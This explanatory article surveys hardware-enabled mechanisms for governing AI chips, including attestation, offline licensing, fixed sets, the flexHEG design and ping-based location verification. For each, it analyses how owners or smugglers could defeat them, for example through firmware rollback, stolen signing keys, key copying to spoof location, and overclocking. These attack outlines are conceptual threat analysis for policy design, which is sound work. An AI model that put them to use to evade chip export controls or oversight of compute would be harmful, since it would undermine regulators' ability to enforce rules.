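# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips, and whether they can withstand attack

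## How a chip can enforce a rule against its owner

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features in AI hardware or its firmware that report on, or limit, how or where someone uses the hardware. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. Most proposals concern the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which companies train and run large AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes network cards and switches, and notes that some mechanisms would need only a software update. A government could use HEMs to enforce export controls or to check what a developer reports about a training run. Rival governments could use them to verify compliance with a treaty.

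*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early statement of the idea from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a rule required one, a current operating licence. CNAS argued that much of the necessary technology was already in wide use. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and an iPhone blocks apps that Apple has not authorised. The iPhone is the closer precedent because it restricts its own buyer. The existing technology still needed hardening against determined attack, which CNAS thought would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

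### Why regulators look to chips

Chips have to be made and shipped, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for governing chips: large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect, governments can cut off the supply of advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC fabricates the chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML makes essential manufacturing equipment. According to figures cited by O'Gara and colleagues, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

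The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, and it revised the rules a year later. These controls apply at the moment of sale, but they rely on someone being able to verify afterwards who is using a chip, notice if it has moved on through a third country, and stop a restricted buyer from renting the same computing power over the internet. Ansari observes that the controls provide no way to do any of this. Smugglers exploit the gap, and HEMs are one proposal for closing it.

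Congress may soon require companies to track advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have them do so through facility inspections, company assurances or location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do it, though they never put this in writing. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another bill in the package would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell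 chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case.

### Keys, signatures and firmware checks

Every proposal relies on a secret stored inside the chip and unknown to the chip's owner. In Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, the secret is a private key unique to each chip. Nvidia says in a developer post that it burns this key into fuses, tiny elements that the factory can set once and nobody can reset.

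In the elliptic-curve scheme that Nvidia uses, the private key is a secret number *d*, and the matching public key is a point *Q* = *dG* on a curve, where *G* is a fixed, publicly known point. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but the reverse is believed to be infeasible, and the scheme is secure only if it is. The chip can use *d* to digitally sign any message. Anyone who has *Q* can then confirm that the holder of *d* signed exactly that message, since changing a single character makes the check fail.

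The chip also checks signatures made by the manufacturer. When an H100 powers up, code permanently fixed in the silicon checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on. The part of the chip that holds the secret key and checks the first code is called the root of trust, because every later check depends on it. Nvidia publishes little about this sequence. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it by intercepting traffic between the GPU and its driver software and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They could not determine which of two security processors performs some of the steps.

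This chain keeps a HEM's rule in place. The firmware might contain an instruction to halt the chip after a set number of clock cycles unless a new licence arrives. An owner who could load their own firmware would leave that instruction out.

An owner could also reinstall firmware from before the rule existed, since it carries a genuine signature too. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes the common defence, a counter inside the chip that can only go up and that records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. This works only if owners raise the counter. If a signed release contains an exploitable bug, any chip whose counter still permits that release remains open to attack, even after the manufacturer ships a fix.

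Attestation reports the result of these checks to a remote party, in a statement signed with the chip's secret key that identifies the chip and the firmware it runs. (The H100 signs with a second key, which it derives from its fused secret.) Cloud companies use attestation mainly alongside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. The protection has a fairly small effect on speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared identical runs with it on and off, and found that it slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% when answering queries and by 10–13% in training across eight GPUs. They measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

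### One exchange, from challenge to verdict

Suppose a regulator's server has to establish whether a particular H100 is running approved firmware. In outline, and following the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the exchange goes like this:

1. The server generates a random number and sends it to the chip as a challenge. Cocoon's *GPU Confidential Computing*, which documents a working system, includes this step. A fresh number each time prevents the owner from replaying an old reply.
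2. The server collects a chain of five certificates from the chip and its driver. A certificate is a signed statement about whose public key is whose. The lowest one covers the key that will sign the reply, the next identifies the individual chip, and the others lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The server uses its own stored copy of the root, since a doctored driver could supply a false one.
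3. The server checks each signature in the chain and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The chip returns a signed report containing 64 records, each with a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of some piece of firmware or configuration. It derives the signing key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of the firmware, so different firmware produces a different key.
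5. The server verifies the signature, confirms that the reply matches its challenge, and compares the fingerprints with reference values that Nvidia signs and publishes. A single mismatch means failure.

A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia chip started up with known firmware. It does not show where the chip is, who owns it or how much computing it has done. A HEM would add those things by building a meter, a clock or a licence check into the firmware. Once the server has confirmed which firmware is running, it can rely on the readings that firmware produces. Nvidia also runs the services that supply the reference values and the revocation list, so a regulator who relied on this exchange would have to trust the company as well as the chip.

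Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs have all the parts described so far. The company has authenticated firmware since its Volta generation. It added firmware revocation in the generations that followed, and an on-chip root of trust and attestation with Hopper, the generation of the H100. Blackwell has them too. For one set of Hopper systems, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrading from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's product brief that a firmware update alone could probably let the H100 support a basic form of offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence. The brief does not specify how much secure memory the chip has for recording used licences.

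The H100's confidential mode is optional. The operator can switch it off with a command from the host computer, and the GPU keeps working; Nvidia describes this as standard operation. A cloud customer who cares about confidentiality can refuse to send data to a machine with the mode off, but a regulator has no such option and needs a check that the owner cannot turn off.

### The owner as attacker

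The central difficulty is that a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) must restrain the party that owns the chip, holds it, and may cut it open. In ordinary cloud use, by contrast, the hardware protects a customer from the operator.

The two situations overlap, since Nvidia already treats the operator as a possible attacker. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues set out, the attacker may control the host's operating system, tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, reflash the GPU's firmware or pull the card from its slot. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as stripping the packaging off a chip to probe its internal wiring, which Gu and colleagues note are technically hard and likely to destroy the silicon. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) also excludes such attacks.

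That deters a cloud company, which would be risking an expensive GPU and its reputation to read one customer's data. But an owner with thousands of chips can afford to ruin a few in a laboratory if the work yields a method for unlocking the rest. Petrie therefore prioritizes defending against attacks that scale cheaply to thousands of chips, and expects many owners to be unable to make delicate hardware modifications.

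Nvidia's white paper also leaves denial of service out of scope. If a cloud operator cuts the power, the customer's data stays secret, so the TEE has worked as intended. But if a chip is supposed to report to a regulator, its owner can evade the report simply by unplugging the network cable.

How much protection is enough depends partly on whether the owner minds getting caught. CNAS distinguished minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone opened it, may deter an owner who needs to appear compliant, provided that inspectors sometimes visit. If the owner bars inspectors, tamper evidence is useless and the chip needs to be tamper-responsive, so that opening it erases the keys or disables the device. Specialists disagree about the standard to aim for. O'Gara and colleagues want mechanisms that resist well-resourced attackers,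 potentially including states. Ansari considers absolute tamper-proofing the wrong goal and would settle for tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections.

### Three ways to fail

Arguments about whether HEMs "work" tend to run together three quite different failures.

One way signature checking could fail is if someone finds a practical method to compute private keys from public ones, or to forge signatures without any key. This would expose every device that relied on the scheme at once, without anyone needing to touch a chip. The manufacturer could send out an update to change the signature scheme in firmware, but it couldn't update the first check, which runs from code fixed in the silicon.

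The damage from a compromised key depends on which key it is. An attacker who extracts the private key from one H100 can sign false reports as that chip until Nvidia revokes the chip's certificate. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is far more valuable, because whoever holds it can make altered firmware look legitimate on every chip that accepts the key. Petrie notes that an attacker might not have to steal this key, since an employee could be persuaded to sign modified firmware or insert a back door.

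The third possibility is that the protected chips work as designed but the owner uses other chips. Better cryptography would not prevent this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new AI chips with a built-in mechanism would take over a year to replace a large fraction of the existing stock. Fitting mechanisms to older chips depends on finding them through self-reporting, intelligence work or whistleblowers. An owner might also use gaming GPUs, which customers have already bought in bulk for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, rent computing power abroad, or combine many weaker chips.

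Some compromise may be tolerable. If unlocking each chip takes weeks of skilled laboratory work, a buyer who needs ten thousand chips gains little from unlocking the first, and the policy can still be mostly effective. A leaked firmware-signing key, however, could unlock all ten thousand at once. A single broken chip is therefore weak evidence about whether the policy works until we know how hard the attack is to repeat.

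### Reporting and restricting

HEMs also differ in what happens when a check fails. CNAS separated "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licenses", which stop the chip when a licence lapses. Location tracking of the kind in the Chip Security Act only reports where a chip is, while offline licensing, which RAND researchers were among the first to propose, restricts the chip's use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents the flexHEG design as able to do either.

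A chip that only reports keeps computing when its reports stop. The regulator learns that something may be wrong, and people then have to act by inspecting the site or refusing further sales. To hide a violation completely, the owner must send false reports, which requires a stolen key or subverted firmware.

If a mechanism restricts the chip, the owner gains nothing by staying silent, because the chip halts when its licence runs out. But the owner can attack the mechanism without having to deceive anyone at a distance. Petrie's list of possible attacks includes tampering with the usage meter and disabling the halting circuit, neither of which involves forging a signature. Restriction is also further from ready. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and places enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. Mistakes are more disruptive too, since a faulty licence check could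 halt a lawful customer's data centre, while a lost report might lead to a phone call. Licensing also creates a new secret to steal, the key the regulator uses to sign licences. As a safeguard, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, before a chip accepts a licence.

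## Licences, cluster limits and the flexHEG design

Offline licensing was presented to policymakers partly as a way to sell more chips. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a working paper called *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. They looked for technical features that could exempt a chip from export classifications 3A090 and 4A090, which the US government uses for high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them. A chip able to limit its own use might then be sold to buyers who cannot have the unrestricted version.

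In their abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp's team outlined the export-control goals that HEMs could serve, the threats they might face and the protections available. They focused on two mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set. Petrie credits them with the idea of comparing several readings of a chip's usage, which would make the meter harder to tamper with. Petrie adds that the owner must be penalised for a mismatch, for example by losing the rest of the current licence.

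Other proposals are similar but more cautious. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (CNAS, 2024) would exempt chips with specified security features from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, would keep today's controls and tighten them only for less secure chips. If the mechanism failed under RAND's version, a restricted buyer would already have chips it could not otherwise have bought, whereas under rebuilding.tech's version the chips would have gone only where current rules already allow.

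### How a licence runs out

Petrie's licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a number of clock cycles and a serial number. The regulator signs it. After the chip starts up and checks its firmware, it looks in memory for a licence and tests it. The chip ID must match its own, the serial number must be higher than any it has used before, the number of cycles must be sensible (not negative, for instance), and the signature must match the regulator's public key. This key is part of the firmware, so an owner cannot swap it without invalidating the manufacturer's signature.

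If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts, checks for another licence and does no computation until it has one. The owner can load the licence file from a drive, so the chip never has to connect to the internet.

Petrie's design limits licences by clock cycles because every chip can already count them and they track time closely. The sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

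A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 2.6 × 10^21 operations under a 30-day licence, which lasts about 2.6 million seconds. Ten thousand such chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, would perform about 10^25 operations before their licences ran out. The regulator has capped what the company can do in a month, but the chips cannot detect whether the company used them for one enormous training run or for answering customers' questions. The regulator gains the power to refuse the next batch of licences, which stops the chips within 30 days.

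Shorter licences would stop them sooner, but the chip may run out of memory for recording used licences. The safest place to record them is a one-way counter made of fuses, the kind that blocks old firmware, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 60 fuses cover five years of monthly licences. However, the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers down, so every restart uses up a licence too. An operator who restarts weekly would use up the 60 fuses in about 14 months. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip send the regulator a new request containing random data at every start, which the regulator signs and returns. This needs no record of old licences, but every restart then depends on a reply from the regulator.

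Owners might also hoard licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attested proof that a chip has used up its old licences before issuing new ones.

### Whether existing chips could do it

Petrie's design requires a chip with firmware verification, rollback protection (the counter that blocks old releases), and memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. For a chip with all three, Petrie estimated three months to a proof of concept, six to a more robust version, and a year to deployment, including on chips already sold. A version built into new hardware would take two to four years.

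In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accept that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but judge it "likely not sufficiently secure" and think regulators could need new chips. They estimate that firmware licences would take one to three years to develop and consider them very unlikely to withstand attack by a state, though cameras and other tamper-evident measures might partly compensate for this weakness.

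Neither side tested a chip. Petrie relied on Nvidia's product brief, and Scher and Thiergart do not describe an attack that defeats the counter. Much of their disagreement comes from having different opponents in mind. Petrie writes mainly about stolen and smuggled chips, while Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking on each other.

Somebody has to install the new firmware on chips already in the field, a problem that better memory would not solve. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of future chip purchases or of the warranty. That might persuade a large cloud company, but it would do little to persuade the owner of smuggled chips, which have no warranty.

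### Fixed sets and large training runs

A licence of this kind applies equally to ten thousand separate chips and a ten-thousand-chip cluster. RAND's other mechanism, the fixed set, limits clustering. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each one to connect only with the others. The chips check one another's IDs cryptographically before they exchange data, and the pod has only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside.

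This hurts training because chips working on the same model have to keep exchanging results. In the usual method, each group of chips processes different data, and after every step the groups share their gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters that each group has calculated from its data. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes. An H100's fast link, at 900 gigabytes a second, could carry that in under a quarter of a second. A connection limited to one megabyte a second would need more than two days, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The same connection could carry roughly 200,000 word fragments a second, so the pod could still serve text to customers.

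Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 chips. At the speeds in the licensing example, one pod would take more than six years to perform 10^25 operations.

The bandwidth limit is weakest against training methods that communicate less. If pods exchanged gradients only once every 500 steps, the two-day wait would average out at under seven minutes a step. Compressing the gradients a hundredfold as well would cut that to four seconds. Whether the resulting model would be any good depends on the method, but Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to improve and already worry about sites of around 5,000 chips pooling their work. Ansari notes that nobody has yet enforced a fixed set on the chips themselves or studied which bandwidth limit would be low enough.

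Enforcing the limit in network equipment would be quicker but less reliable. Network cards and switches detect only the devices directly attached to them, so none can determine the cluster's size. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the AI chips could encrypt all their outgoing traffic instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates that fixed sets would take under a year, firmware licensing up to a year and flexHEG several years. These estimates come from the proponents' own papers, so they add no independent support.

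### The flexHEG design

Each of RAND's mechanisms enforces one kind of rule, whereas the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) could enforce rules that nobody has written yet. David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad" and worked at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), came up with the concept. A memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), requires that owners have no way around the device and that it be able to apply whatever rules governments agree on.

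Dalrymple originally wanted a device that would apply the rules by itself, with no software bugs and no reports to any authority. Governments would not need to know who owned it. In his talk *flexHEG*, he pointed to a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA as evidence that programmers can write software free of exploitable bugs. The 2025 report he co-wrote, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is more modest. It accepts that a chip cannot observe malicious intent and that nobody could justify completely trusting a device that has not been widely used. Early versions would therefore need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a list of who owns the devices and where they are, which would remove much of the promised privacy.

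*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the companion report on engineering, proposes putting a small open-source "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip and enclosing both. In the preferred layout, all data and instructions pass through an "interlock" that the guarantee processor can read and control, so it can check what goes in and out without relying on the AI chip's own reports. The guarantee processor also controls the encryption keys, which determine which other chips can read the output. This would reproduce a fixed set of chips, but the rule-makers could later change which chips belong to it.

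Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network card, because outsiders could replace the card without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary. But chips in the same server can exchange data without going through that card, so the enclosure would have to surround the whole server. An interlock closer to the chip could monitor more of its data but would have to work much faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic that leaves through an H100's ordinary data connection would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for its fast links to other GPUs and 11% for its main memory. They hope to keep the whole system's overhead to around 1–2% in ordinary use.

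The enclosure might have a fine wire mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh would change its electrical properties and trigger the tamper response, which could be a surge from a capacitor that destroys the chip. The enclosure also has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Larger enclosures are easier to build and cool, but technicians cannot replace a failed GPU without breaking the seal, and an attacker who gets past the enclosure's defences can reach everything inside.

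### Counting operations across chips

Enforcing a limit on training requires a total of operations across the whole cluster, but adding the running totals that chips send each other can overstate it. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back marked "3,000". If A adds that to its own 2,000, it counts those 2,000 twice and gets 5,000, though the two chips have performed only 3,000.

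Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each interlock keep a separate count for every chip that has contributed. Every data transfer includes a copy of the sender's log. For each chip, the receiver keeps the larger of its own count and the count in the incoming log, then adds the counts for all chips to get the total. A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

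Owners could try to hide the operations already used to train a model by taking it out of the system half-trained and bringing it back as ordinary training data. To counter this, an auditor could inspect incoming data and vouch for its hash, or the interlock could accept large files only after a delay. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

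This bookkeeping works only if each interlock can count the operations its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's performance counters, reading its instructions or estimating from power use. Using the counters requires some trust in the AI chip, and power use gives only an approximation. For stronger evidence, developers would declare each operation and the guarantee processor would recompute random samples, but this method still needs considerable research.

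Even if the count is accurate, a developer could evade the limit by training several smaller networks separately, each under the limit, and routing every question to the most suitable one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges this and says such a system would probably perform worse than a single large network, so regulators might compensate by setting lower limits.

### Changing the rules, and building the device

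The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if at least *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed them. A small adjustment might need fewer signatures than a complete rewrite, and an update could change who gets to sign the next one. Owners could refuse to install a stricter rule, so Petrie and Aarne would tie updates to licences. Each licence would specify the oldest acceptable version, and a chip running anything older would stop working. With three-month licences, an owner could delay a new rule for up to three months.

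Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. Their labour estimates for the four main projects total very roughly 50 to 90 person-years. If the parts fit existing hardware easily, deployment could follow in two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for chip designers to produce new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that these would displace the old ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after the design work starts. Writing in April 2025, they wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which only their fastest case allows.

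Some pieces of a flexHEG exist. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project led by Northrop Grumman that pairs an Nvidia GPU with a security component, which enables the GPU only after checking that its surroundings are safe. That project protects the owner's data but does not restrain the owner. *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers money for prototypes of several HEMs, including location verification. None of this amounts to a complete flexHEG. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. It also criticised existing designs for being all-or-nothing and proposed slowing a chip by degrees.

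### The kill-switch objection

If a chip needs a licence for any use, the licensing authority has a remote off switch. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges this and adds that no other kind of off switch works reliably, since an owner can block a "stop" signal but cannot create a missing licence. Critics object that the power to disable whole data centres would attract hackers and hostile governments, and that the government holding it might abuse it. Nvidia, one of these critics, said publicly in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any. The drafters of the Chip Security Act avoided mandating kill switches, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

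Stealing the licence-signing key would mainly let a thief keep chips running. A saboteur who wanted to stop the chips could destroy the key or knock the licensing office offline, then wait for existing licences to expire. Petrie's serial numbers seem to allow a faster attack. Each chip accepts only licences with a higher number than the last one it used, so a thief with the key and access to the host computers could give every chip a licence with the highest possible number. The chips would then reject all genuine licences, unless the designers had limited how far the number could jump.

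Sharing the signing power helps against theft, but it can make a shutdown easier. Suppose seven governments hold keys and a licence needs five signatures. A thief must now steal five keys, but any three governments can halt the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no government can shut the chips down alone, but a thief with a single stolen key can issue licences. A high threshold is safer for changes to the rules. For routine renewals, whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether wrongful shutdown or wrongful use is worse.

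Open designs address the suspicion of hidden backdoors. Petrie and Aarne would publish the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also consider fitting three processors from different manufacturers and following their majority vote. Publishing the design would do nothing about a publicly known power to disable chips.

The most direct answer is to give the device fewer powers. If a flexHEG is set up only to verify claims, there is no licence for anyone to withhold, and the flexHEG design would keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Where governments do want licences, a chip whose licence has expired could permanently keep some minimum functions, such as working in small clusters or running approved models. No authority could take these functions away, but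 if they contained a security flaw, owners could also refuse to install the fix.

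## Verifying where a chip is

Smugglers have sent hundreds of thousands of restricted AI chips to China, but nobody has a reliable count. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025. That is about the computing power of one or two leading AI supercomputers in early 2026. Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such figures are. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research institute, have built statistical models from these cases, but they have to guess what share of smuggling goes undetected. The total is twice what investigators have found if that share is half, and ten times as much if it is 90%.

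A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describing how this usually happens. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

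Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned him behind closed doors for 11 hours, mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang denied knowing of any diversion by Megaspeed. But Representative Gregory Meeks, who took part, says Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*).

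The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, uses trade data, intelligence, industry tips and checks at customers' sites to look for smuggling. Location verification would add a routine way to notice when a chip has left the place its buyer declared.

### Timing the reply

The leading method is ping-based location verification, which uses the time a chip takes to answer as a limit on how far away it can be. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and sends it back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. If the round trip took time *T*, the chip spent at least *p* of that producing the signature, and signals travel no faster than *v*, then the distance *d* between server and chip satisfies

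*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, and the regulator cautiously sets *p* to zero. Light travels 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is within 1,500 km. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is 1,000 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. It could still be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia.

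A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the speed of light limits the chip only to within 6,000 km of the server, a circle that includes both Singapore and Beijing. The chip may be in China, or the data centre may just have a congested connection.

An owner can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove it. That suits a regulator who only wants to confirm that a chip is outside China, because slowing the reply makes the chip look more suspicious. It's less helpful for finding a missing chip, since added delay can distort the estimate of its location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) treats these as separate problems, recommending that the first be tackled as soon as possible and considering the second unsolved.

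The distance limit can fail if *v* is set too low or *p* too high. IAPS warns that an owner with dark fibre (private cable free of other traffic) could answer faster than ordinary internet measurements would predict. A limit based on typical internet delays would then fail, while one based on the speed of light would hold. If the regulator allows five milliseconds for signing and the owner manages it in one, the chip could be 600 km farther away than the limit allows, assuming signals travel at light speed.

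The strictest limit requires landmarks close to the chips. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server in Hanoi would need to receive a reply in under a millisecond to prove that the chip was in Vietnam. Routers and signing can easily take that long.

### What happens if the owner copies the key

The timing calculation locates whichever device holds the key. If the owner can copy the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer in Singapore can answer the landmark's challenges while the GPU runs in Shenzhen. Otherwise, that computer has to forward every challenge to the chip and wait for the reply, which adds a delay that shows up in the timing.

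More landmarks would not solve the problem of a copied key. Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved a general result about this in *Position Based Cryptography*, presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2009. They asked whether a device could prove its position to a group of verifiers if being there was its only credential. They showed that no protocol can guarantee this under the following assumptions:

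- The device holds no secret that the attackers lack.
- Several attackers work together, from positions of their choice other than the claimed one.
- Messages travel at the speed of light and computation takes no time.
- Nothing limits how much data the attackers can intercept, store and pass on.

The attackers need no unusual computing power, so the usual assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard do not help the verifiers.

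The attack is easiest to follow on a straight line, with a landmark at each end, the claimed position in the middle, and an accomplice on either side of the middle, at equal distances from it. Each accomplice intercepts the challenge from the nearer landmark and sends a copy to the other accomplice. Once they both have both challenges, each works out the reply that a chip at the claimed position would give and sends it to the nearer landmark. If each accomplice is 100 km from the middle, the challenge travels 100 km less to reach it, and the reply travels 100 km less on the way back. The copied challenge has to travel exactly those 200 km between the accomplices, so both replies arrive on time.

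The theorem does not apply to a chip with a secret key, because the accomplices cannot sign without that key. Once they have copies of it, the first assumption holds again and no arrangement of landmarks can restore the guarantee. Chandran and colleagues found that verifiers can get around this by sending bursts of data too large for the attackers to capture in full, but the verifiers must know the limits of the attackers' equipment.

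### Recognising the chip without a key

A verifier could instead identify a GPU by its physical quirks. Tee and Happel (2026) propose this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* because an attacker with laboratory equipment might extract the key. Before a chip is sold, the regulator would run a test on it with many random inputs, called seeds, and store the results. After the sale, a landmark would send the chip one of the unused seeds, time the reply and compare the result with the stored one.

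In the test, the GPU's processing blocks all compete to increase the same counter, and small manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it. This order, recorded over many rounds, is the chip's fingerprint. The seed determines which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits.

Tee and Happel ran the test 480 times on 24 rented H200 GPUs, ten times per chip with each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs to register the chip and the other two to try to recognise it. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a separate test on eight GPUs, 16 seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

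The results show that GPUs of the same model differ measurably. But finding the closest match among 24 known chips is far easier than identifying one among several hundred thousand, or rejecting an unregistered chip. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still have to establish whether a fingerprint stays stable through shipping, restarts and changes in temperature.

The bigger difficulty may be that an owner could speed up the test. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a round trip between Singapore and Hong Kong through fibre takes about 26 milliseconds. Running the test 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the whole journey. Tee and Happel mention that an owner could gain time by overclocking, which means running a chip above its normal speed. The scheme also fails if an attacker can simulate the chip quickly enough. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different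 tests, so that an owner who has beaten the known ones might still fail a new one.

### Costs and alternatives

IAPS's 2024 report estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers costing about $25,000 each annually. Even the upper figure is small compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

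Regulators might not have to build all those servers. According to Transformer, developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 using servers from Google's cloud. The demonstration shows that an H100 can sign a reply and a server can time it, but not that the method can stop a determined owner from cheating.

GPS is accurate to within a few metres in good conditions, compared with roughly 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods. But its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and IAPS noted that equipment costing about $200 could fake them.

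The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method on whether its results are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and applied these criteria to five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
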